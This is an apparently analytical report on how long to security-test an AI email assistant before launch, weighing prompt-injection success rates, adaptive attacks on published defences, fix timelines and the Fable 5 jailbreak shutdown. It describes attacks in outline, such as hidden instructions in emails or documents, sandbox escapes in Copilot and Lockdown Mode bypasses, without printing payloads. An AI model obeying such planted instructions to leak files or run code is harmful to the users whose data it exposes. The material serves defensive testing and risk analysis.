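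The rule of three assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers change a message when it fails, keep using one that works and share it with others. Suppose testers try each of 10,000 messages once, and one of them works half the time while the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.005%, and the test has only a 50% chance of revealing the flaw. An attacker who finds the successful message and sends it to 10,000 users can expect 5,000 leaks, compared with the 0.5 expected from 10,000 messages at the average rate.

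Tests with known attacks provide little evidence of how well a product resists new ones. In CAISI's hijacking experiment, an attack developed for the model succeeded about seven times as often as the best existing attack. A short review that relies on known attacks gives an estimate closer to the lower success rate. Testers need time with the actual product to develop attacks that approach the higher rate.

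Automated attackers can do some of that work quickly. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August 2026 update. Direct attacks by the user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The rates for two other versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%.

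The higher figure is the relevant one for a company whose assistant reads email from strangers. TechRepublic points out that the rates describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product. An automated attacker also tends to repeat certain kinds of attack. If a developer trains a model to resist that attacker and then uses the same attacker to test it, a low success rate may partly reflect the model's training on those attacks. The company can run such a tool on every new build, but people who would try different attacks should test the product too.

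### Expert hours to break a model

Success rates depend on what counts as an attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours between models about six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

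This progress makes a short review less informative. Suppose a tester has the same chance of success in every hour and takes seven hours on average to succeed. The tester would break the model about 35% of the time in three hours, and about 68% of the time in an eight-hour day. The older model took ten minutes on average, so three hours would almost always be enough to break it. If a company kept using a three-hour test, most of its reviews would change from failures to passes, although an expert with a working week could still break the model almost every time.

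Another 40-fold improvement would raise the average time to find a universal jailbreak to 280 hours, or seven working weeks for one person. Two testers working for two weeks would then find one about 44% of the time. These times are based on skilled specialists, so a company's own staff might need longer.

The averages also combine very different results for different subjects. Davies reports that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He found models with openly released weights 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. General capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so a high score on capability benchmarks is poor evidence of security. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort.

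The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of such evaluations, but its jailbreak results don't transfer directly to the email assistant. A prompt injection needs to cause only one harmful action, and the attacker usually can't hold a conversation with the model. The results still suggest that skilled testers can often find a way to break a system within days, but need longer to learn how many ways there are, which ones share a cause and whether a fix stops them.

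### Why later flaws cost more to find

Security engineers have measured how bug discovery slows in ordinary software as testing continues. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google has run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed over four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs.

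Böhme and Falk found that extra machines find the same bugs much sooner. Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed for 166 fuzzing runs to end in a crash from almost six hours to less than a minute. Finding additional bugs in the same time was much harder, because each further bug required multiplying the number of machines, for instance doubling it. They calculated this by rescaling the times in recorded runs and assumed that the machines would share their progress perfectly, so they regard their estimate of the number of machines needed as a lower bound.

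To explain the pattern, they give each flaw its own chance of discovery. If p_i is the chance that one random input reveals flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is the sum over all flaws of the formula for repeated attempts:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

A flaw that each test input has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering usually appears after about 1,000 inputs, and a flaw with a one in a million chance after about a million. If there are as many flaws with chances between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 as between one in 2,000 and one in 4,000, and so on, each doubling of the number of inputs adds about the same number of discoveries. In one test, a flaw appeared within 20 seconds in all 20 runs on a single machine. Two other flaws never appeared within 20 seconds, even with the equivalent of about a thousand machines.

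The release formula for unknown flaws assumed that every flaw was equally easy to find, and the best launch date changes if that is wrong. Suppose each doubling of testing time reveals g more flaws. After T weeks, testers find new ones at the rate g / (T × ln 2) per week. If each flaw found before launch saves s and each week of testing costs c, the best time to stop is:

T* = g × s / (c × ln 2)

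If each doubling of testing time finds two more flaws, each flaw found saves $0.4m and each week of testing costs $0.5m, the company should test for about 2.3 weeks. If the damage per flaw doubles, the best testing time also doubles, to 4.6 weeks. Under the earlier formula, each doubling of the damage added a fixed 2.8 weeks. When flaws vary widely in difficulty, very costly breaches can therefore justify much longer reviews than the earlier formula suggests.

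A short review removes the easy flaws, which an attacker using the same methods as the testers would probably also find first. This makes the first few days of review especially valuable. The benefit is smaller if attackers work differently, since a flaw that is hard for a fuzzer to reach may be obvious to a person reading the manual.

A slowdown can also end without warning. When Böhme and Falk ran a fuzzer for three months on libxml2, a library for processing data files, it suddenly began reaching new code faster. Prompt injection may not slow down the way fuzzing does. In the competition with 464 attackers, successes never slowed, perhaps because the participants invented attacks and learned from them, whereas a fuzzer mostly generates and varies inputs at random.

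### What different reviewers miss in the same software

More hours from the same reviewer may add less than a few hours from someone else. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known security flaws of three common types, and no developer found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a company that hires productive reviewers needs time to check their reports.

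A warning doesn't always help. In another experiment, on flaws in how programs check their input, many developers who had missed the flaw found it once the researchers told them it existed, but sixty participants still could not.

Finifter and Wagner's *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* compared a human reviewer with an automated tool on nine versions of the same web application, each written by a different team of professional programmers. Finifter read the source code of all nine, and then he and Wagner attacked the running programs with a commercial scanner. Manual review found 71 flaws and the scanner found 39. Only 19 flaws were found by both, so the two methods together found 91.

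The 20 flaws that Finifter missed show why repeating a method is a weak check on it. In eight cases, he had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program, so he knew what to look for but overlooked it. More time might have helped him find these. Another eight were in ready-made framework code outside his review, so finding them required a wider scope. For the last four, he had found nothing similar in that program and may have lacked the necessary knowledge. The scanner also missed flaws, including all the insecure password storage that Finifter found by reading the code.

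The overlap between two separate reviews gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. The scanner found 19 of the 71 flaws that Finifter found, or about 27%. If it found the same share of all flaws in the nine programs, its total of 39 implies about 146 flaws, of which neither review found about 55. That estimate is probably too high, because the two methods tended to find different kinds of flaw, which reduces the overlap. When both reviewers find the same easy flaws, the estimate is too low.

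The email company can use this method by giving two testers the same build and having them work separately for a few days. If one finds eight flaws and the other finds six, and four of these are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The testers have found ten of them, so about two remain. If they have only one flaw in common, the estimated total is 48 and about 35 remain. These estimates are crude, but the second is a strong warning against launching. A single tester with twice the time could not have produced it.

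*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compares four methods of finding vulnerabilities on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. The methods are static tools, which scan the source code; dynamic tools, which automatically attack the running program; systematic manual testing, in which a person writes and follows a list of test cases; and exploratory manual testing, in which a person improvises.

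| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Average flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static tools | 823 | 142 | 1.17 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 2.22 |
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 17 | 0.55 |

The hourly rates come from student teams who worked on part of the system, so they don't match the totals exactly. Exploratory testers found the most flaws per hour and half of the study's 329 more severe flaws, which seems to favour a time-limited red team. But 62 students did this testing, and they found fewer than three flaws each on average, according to Elder and colleagues. Of the severe flaws the students found, 100 were of one common type. In an earlier study that Elder and colleagues replicated, one person explored a different medical records system for 15 hours and found nothing.

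The methods' findings hardly overlapped. Of the 823 flaws that static tools found, only one was also found by another method. Dropping a single tool would have left between 4 and 588 flaws undetected, and dropping a whole method would have left between 11 and 822. False alarm rates also varied widely. One dynamic tool raised 2,862 alerts, of which about 91% were false, while about 98% of the static tools' alerts were correct. In a compressed two-week review, staff could easily spend most of their time sorting through false alarms if they chose the wrong tool.

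None of these experiments compared a short review with a full audit of the same AI product, so the email company can't use them to estimate how many more flaws it would find in another six weeks. Finifter and Wagner came closest to testing the effect of time. Finifter spent between 99 and 256 minutes on each program, and his faster reviews did not find fewer flaws. But the nine programs differed, and he chose how long to spend on each, so he may have spent less time where the code was easier to check.

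A direct test would need two teams of similar skill and one unchanging build. One team would attack the product from outside for two weeks, while the other carried out a full audit. Researchers could then compare the number, severity and overlap of the findings, and later see which of the missed flaws attackers used. This would take a lot of work. Elder and colleagues needed four graduate students to compare four methods on OpenMRS. Together the students worked eleven months full-time and another twenty part-time, and they had help from others.

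The indirect evidence is still strong enough to guide a compressed review. The company should use several methods, since each finds flaws that the others miss, and it should give at least one reviewer the source code and design documents. It has no good basis for assuming that eight weeks of testing would find four times as many flaws as two weeks. The evidence is weaker for attacks on the model itself, because most of these experiments studied conventional web applications, where a flaw is either present or absent.

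### Shortened testing at AI laboratories

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days. Evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 but sometimes had less than a week for newer models. One person testing a model at the time called the change "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarise the report.

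The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. They also said there were fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks that testers found. City AM adds that some of the company's researchers said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping with biological weapons.

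When the publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. The reply did not establish how long the evaluators had. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so tightly restricted that they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. If so, outsiders have little chance of checking the company's general assurances.

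Eight sources make it likely that many evaluators had less time, but the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality. Automated attackers can make more attempts in a day than a team of people can in months, and an evaluator with good tools and full access may learn more in a week than one without them would in six weeks. The sources' complaint about resources is harder to answer, because specialists still have to design tests for new dangers and interpret the results, and engineers still have to fix the problems found.

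AISI's experts needed about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in the stronger models they tested in 2025. A week was therefore long enough for skilled people to show that a model's safeguards could fail, but it left little time for anything after that. If testers find flaws at a steady rate and each takes three days to repair and retest, a five-day test lets engineers fix only 40% of the flaws before launch, while a 60-day test lets them fix 95%. Even if both tests found the same flaws, the longer one would produce a safer product.

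A deadline also changes which findings people report. An evaluator who notices something odd on the fourth day of five may not have time to confirm it, and a company close to launch is unlikely to delay over an unconfirmed suspicion. Other evaluators may skip difficult questions they know they can't answer in time. Readers can't tell from the final list of flaws how much was missed in these ways.

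Embedded evaluators could relieve some of this pressure. They work inside a laboratory while it develops a model, so they don't have to wait for a nearly finished version. They can prepare tests months before launch, read internal results, ask engineers why a safeguard failed and check whether a fix addresses the cause. Their review can last as long as development does without delaying the launch.

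Embedded evaluators depend on the laboratory for access, so they may hesitate to criticise it, and a confidentiality agreement could stop them from publishing what they find. Many of their early results will also concern versions that nobody outside the laboratory ever uses. Training or new safeguards can change a model's behaviour shortly before launch, so embedded evaluators still need several days with the final version to repeat the most important tests.

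## How long fixes take and whether they hold

Once a review has found a flaw, the launch date depends on how long the repair takes. The possible repairs for the hidden email would take anywhere from an afternoon to most of a year. Some would close this leak permanently, while others would stop the testers' email but not a reworded one.

### Five kinds of fix

| What changes | In the email assistant | How to retest it |
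|---|---|---|
| A code bug | Correct a file permission that an engineer set too loosely | Repeat the original attack and check similar code elsewhere |
| A permission or feature | Stop the assistant from sending files to outside addresses | Try every other route by which data could leave |
| A filter around the model | Screen each email for hidden instructions | Ask people who know how the filter works to get past it, and count the genuine emails it blocks |
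| The model's training | Switch to a version trained to ignore instructions in emails | Develop new attacks against that version and check that it still does ordinary work |
| The product's design | Separate the part that reads emails from the part that can act | Attack the design with full knowledge of its rules |

Fixes are best documented for code bugs. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, examined 131 security flaws in five open-source programs. The average time from disclosure to patch was 52 days, but developers patched 43.4% of the flaws within a week and took more than a month to patch a third of them. Of 21 flaws with detailed bug reports, nine took two to six attempts to patch correctly, and in one case the last attempt came 96 days after the first.

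Microsoft took about as long to fix a recent bug in the software beneath Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers at the security company Rubrik found that by hiding instructions in a document, they could break out of the sealed area where Copilot runs code and then question a victim's Copilot about private files. Rubrik reported the bug in February 2026 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in April, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. Customers did not have to do anything.

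Switching off a vulnerable feature can be much faster than patching it. When the Stagefright flaw in Android phones became public in July 2015, owners could block the worst attacks by changing one setting. The patch came in August, about four months after the flaw's discovery. But Huang and colleagues found that only 25.2% of the flaws they checked had such a workaround, and many workarounds disabled more than they needed to. An AI assistant's tools are usually separate functions, so its developer can probably remove one with less effect on the others.

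This kind of fix can fail if it misses a route that nobody thought of. OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT that restricts outside connections and switches off risky features. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers at Check Point got around it through pop-up windows, which the restrictions did not fully cover, and that OpenAI had to patch the gap. Microsoft had a similar problem after it repaired EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a hidden instruction leak data from Copilot. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* describes three later leaks that used other routes. Microsoft has patched all three, and the researchers found no sign that attackers had used them.

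A safeguard can fail by acting too late. The AI agent Manus had one that warned users about hostile instructions in their email. In a Salt Labs test, the warning appeared only after the agent had run the hostile code, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

Companies often change filters and training together, which makes it hard to tell how long either change takes. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. By 22 December it had given all users a retrained model with stronger safeguards, after using its own automated attacker to find a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) does not date the discovery, so the two months between launch and that date are only a rough guide to the repair time. The email company rents its model,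 so it would have to wait for its supplier to release a better version.

Design changes take longest. Microsoft needed most of a year to rework Recall, a Windows feature that stores images of the user's screen. A redesign can also make a product less useful, for example if the product now asks for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

### Twelve defences attacked again

A fix that passes its retest may still fail against an attacker who has studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually measured with a fixed list of old attacks or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

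Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested each defence against attackers who could adapt to it. Their automated methods repeatedly generated attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising versions. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

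| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Added text reminds the model of its real task or tells it to refuse harmful requests | Above 95% against all three |
| Training | The model learns from examples of known attacks | 96% to 100% against all three |
| Filtering | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% against one, above 90% against three |
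| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test to see whether the text has hijacked the model | 95% against one, over 80% against the other |

One of the trained models, MetaSecAlign, had allowed only 2% of attacks to succeed on a standard benchmark, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

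Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, the filter's own confidence score. The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so the attackers' success rates do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But if the email company spends a month adding warnings to the model's instructions and installing a ready-made filter, these results are strong evidence that a determined attacker would still get through.

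### Stronger defences in 2026

Nasr and colleagues thought training was more promising when the attacks kept improving as the model learned to resist them. OpenAI has since tried this on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that trained against several defending models at once, so that each side had to adapt as the other improved. Over about six months, OpenAI used earlier versions of the attacker to train each of its main models from GPT-5.2 onwards.

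The results were much better than those of the 12 earlier defences. In a recreation of a public competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time, even without the usual safeguards around the model. None of the human attacks saved from that competition worked. With other types of attack and task that OpenAI had kept out of training, the success rate ranged from 11% to just under 50%. Wallace and colleagues conclude that robustness "remains far from solved".

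In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) came to a similar view with a different test. They had 16 AI agents work together and share notes. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had up to 320 tries to make a target model take a harmless action that the user had not requested. The most robust target, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every try in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries, but in only 66% after all 320.

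Those figures come from tests in which Argon was also the attacker. When weaker Gemini models attacked it, Argon withstood 150 tries in virtually every scenario. A defence can therefore become less effective as attackers get better models, even if the product does not change. A company that delays for six months to strengthen its model may face stronger attackers at launch than the ones it tested against.

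The rates probably overstate the danger to a complete product. Google had switched off its outside filters, and a model may be more willing to take a harmless action than a harmful one. In a smaller test with the filters on, a different attacker had 25 tries at each of 80 scenarios and broke 6 of them against the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Attackers also do worse when they cannot practise on the target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. A company that can keep attackers from testing its product therefore has some protection, but anyone can open an account with a public email assistant and practise on their own inbox.

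The most encouraging results come from checks that do not rely on a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defence set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually broke. When ordinary program code inspected each answer before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, the attacker was after secrets that the researchers had planted, and code can find a known secret far more easily than it can recognise a private file.

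Designs that put fixed rules around an agent's actions, such as CaMeL and Progent, could protect more than a list of secrets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes retesting them against an attacker who knows the rules and may try to trick the user into approving an action. The testers would also record how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks for approval. When the proposal appeared, it was still unknown whether these designs would survive a strong attack of this kind.

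A clean retest can also mean that the attack tool did not work. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new way to train models against prompt injection, tried an adaptive attack that in most cases never got a first success to build on. The paper does not count this in its defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Before the email company trusts a clean result on the repaired assistant, it should check that its attack tool can break the unrepaired one.

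### Why waiting may change little

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fortune (2025) reports that Brave had also warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable. Both companies sell browsers, so they have an interest in presenting the weakness as an industry-wide problem. But David C and Bruce Schneier, who don't sell browsers, also expect no complete remedy, and the 2026 tests support them so far.

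If nothing about the product or the threat changes during a delay, the company faces the same decision on the new date. If waiting was right in the first week, it will be right every week after, and the company has in effect cancelled the product. Otherwise, the delay has lost the company money without any benefit.

A partial repair may not lower the risk enough to justify launching. In the earlier example, an exploit would cost $30m, each week of delay costs $0.5m and the break-even hazard is about 1.7% a week. If four weeks of work on a filter would lower the hazard from 3% to 2%, the company would spend $2m on the delay and the hazard would still be above break-even. If the same work would lower it to 1%, the company could launch once the work was done. The team therefore needs to estimate how far the repair will reduce the hazard, as well as how long it will take.

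### Closing one path in days

The company can avoid much of this problem by reducing the damage a successful attack can do. If the assistant has no way to send files to outsiders, a hidden instruction to send them will fail however well an attacker words it, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

Suppose this change cuts the loss from an exploit from $30m to $3m, and that customers who wanted the missing feature cost the company $0.2m a week in lost business. With the hazard still at 3%, the company's choices for each week look like this:

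| Choice | Expected cost per week |
|---|---|
| Launch with every feature | $0.9m |
| Wait | $0.5m |
| Launch without sending files | $0.29m |

The reduced launch has the smallest downside, even though nobody has solved prompt injection. It also lets the company release part of the product while working on a better design.

A milder change is to require the user's approval for each outgoing file. OpenAI designed the Atlas agent to ask before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and advises people to stay logged out of websites when possible while using it. Approval works only if the request appears before the action and the user reads it. The company should use ordinary code to write the request, with the real file name and address, because a hijacked model could describe the action as something harmless.

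Two weeks is probably enough for this work if the assistant's tools are already separate. Engineers could disable outgoing files in the first few days. Testers could spend the rest of the time looking for other ways data could get out, such as links, shared documents and web browsing, since the Copilot and ChatGPT repairs both left such routes open. If they find a route that engineers can't close in time, the company can switch off the tool that uses it as well.

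A team should also repeat the original attack enough times to detect a partial fix. Suppose the hidden email worked on 15% of tries. If 20 tries all fail after the repair, the team can be fairly sure the attack now works less often, because an unchanged assistant would produce that result only about 4% of the time. But an assistant that still leaked on 5% of tries would pass the same test 36% of the time.

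Some harm would remain possible. A hostile email could still make the assistant leave an urgent message out of its summary, as happened in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. The company would have to decide whether it can accept that risk, and a named person should sign that decision.

### The claim that late fixes cost 100 times more

People who argue for delay often cite a rule that a flaw costs up to 100 times more to fix after release. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of the effect to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related works. Boehm's evidence came from large systems built in the 1970s at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, and the individual data points were never available for others to check. The increase he found was much smaller for small projects.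 Later writers often repeated the claim without new evidence. Of nine "studies" of rising costs cited in one table, only Boehm's book used real project data.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the idea on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers logged their time as they worked. A typical design flaw took 11 minutes to fix in a design review and 13 minutes in system testing, near the end of the project. For flaws in the requirements, the times were 13 and 24 minutes. The only statistically significant increase was threefold, from 8 minutes to 24.

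These records end before delivery, so they do not directly measure the cost of repairs after release. Menzies and colleagues argue that the lack of a steep rise in their data still counts against a general rule, because Boehm's curve for large projects had already risen 100-fold by delivery. But most of their projects were small, and all used a development method promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects after delivery, but did not provide the underlying data. The 100-times rule may be true of some large systems, but nobody has shown that it holds generally.

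There is also less reason to expect a late repair to cost much more than an early one when the AI product is hosted. Huang and colleagues noted that many phone models still had no usable version of the Stagefright patch after it came out, but the email company can repair its assistant for every customer at once. A late repair would probably still cost somewhat more, because the company's engineers would have to avoid disrupting customers and find out whether anyone had used the flaw.

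The ratio affects the best launch date. In the earlier example with 20 unknown flaws, each flaw that reached users cost an extra $0.4m, and the best time to launch was after about 5.5 weeks of testing. If a repair costs $5,000 before launch and 100 times more afterwards, the best time moves to about 8.8 weeks. If it costs only three times more afterwards, the best time moves by less than a day. A team that adopts the 100-times rule without checking it could therefore delay for about three weeks because of data from the 1970s. The possible damage from a breach is a much better reason to wait, and the team should estimate it separately.

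### What to ask before choosing a date

Before the email company picks a new date, it should decide what will be measurably different at the end of the delay. The goal needs to be more specific than "the assistant will be more secure," which is too vague to test. For example, the company could require that the assistant can no longer send a file outside the company without the user's approval, and that two testers who know how the block works have tried for three days to get around it and failed. For a new filter, it could set a target for the success rate of fresh attacks and a limit on how many genuine emails the filter may block.

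Before the work starts, the team should write down what difference it expects the delay to make and what it will do if the fix falls short. If nobody can name a difference, the company should choose between launching with fewer features, accepting the risk and cancelling the product.

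## What happened to AI products that shipped with serious flaws

Past launches of flawed AI products show who found the flaws, how quickly the news spread and which consequences a company that accepts the risk is likely to overlook. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew three days after launch under a government order, although the company knew of no harm from the flaw.

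### What Anthropic knew before launching Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities but went to the general public with filters. When a filter detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data, according to Anthropic's launch announcement.

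Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, while Fable 5, with its filters on, performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Bypassing the filters would be dangerous to the extent that it gave the public abilities that Opus 4.8 lacked.

Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. An external bug bounty accounted for more than 1,000 of those hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent harmful hacking requests as single messages, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

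Still, Anthropic disclosed on launch day that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic added that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. The bounty's clean result is also consistent with a fair amount of risk. If every hour of attack had the same small chance of success, the rule of three would put the upper limit on that chance at about 3 in 1,000. At that limit, one skilled attacker might need only 333 hours on average, or about eight working weeks.

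Anthropic launched with a remaining risk that it had described publicly. It made the filters stricter than it wanted, and they blocked many harmless requests, so in effect it accepted a less useful product in order to launch early. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

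### From launch to shutdown in three days

Amazon's researchers found a bypass within two days. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and promptly reported the finding to the company.

The finding reached the government on 11 June. According to people familiar with Amazon, cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* (Financial Express) relays a different account from Politico, whose source said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

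The two sides also disagree about the next day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. The AI Daily Brief, drawing on Politico, describes three calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but would not commit to a withdrawal.

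The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required official approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

### The government's case

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a post on X in which David Sacks, a presidential adviser, set out the administration's argument. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had broken the barrier between the consumer product and the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to repair the barrier or withdraw the model. Sacks also argued that Anthropic could hardly call a bypass of the safeguards minor, because it had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos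 as a cyberweapon.

Officials also cited a review of Amazon's findings by the National Security Agency (NSA), which they regarded as proof, according to The AI Daily Brief. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials told Politico the export controls were a last resort.

A temporary withdrawal could be justified even if the bypass was less serious than officials feared. Anthropic could restore a model within hours, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Going offline for a few days could be worth it if an investigation in that time might show whether the bypass reached the dangerous abilities. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a blog post by thezvi that is scathing about the order, still says that Anthropic should have taken the model down and accepts that the White House needs the power to demand a withdrawal when it has a good reason.

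But the bypass was probably not the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about Fable and that it blocks access from inside China. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

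Relations between Anthropic and the government had already worsened over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. Because these other disputes may have contributed to the shutdown, the case is weak evidence that a similar bypass in another company's product would lead to one.

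### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic argued that the finding was trivial and that withdrawing a model over it would set an impossible standard. It later tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

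Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and came to a similar conclusion. The researchers had used open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and they needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. She wrote that this "should never have triggered an export control", in comments that thezvi reproduces. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had engaged her to review the research, so she was not wholly independent. Security specialists also signed an open letter disputing that Fable 5 gave attackers any unique advantage.

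The comparison with other models is strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself. If Opus 4.8 can find every flaw in the sample, the sample cannot show whether Fable 5 would have found more in harder code with its filters bypassed. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

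In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the standard being applied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models for them "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The UK institute's tests support the claim about safeguards, since its experts found some way past those of every system they examined.

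Press accounts in June said that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, but they eventually accepted a less strict standard and lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked the one technique. Requiring companies to take a product offline to repair every reported bypass would not halt all launches, but it would be expensive. If each repair took 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable, and a new bypass turned up after every 60 days on sale, the product would be off the market about 24% of the time.

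Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two measures. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models, so governments would need their own testers to check the scores.

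### What the repair and the shutdown cost

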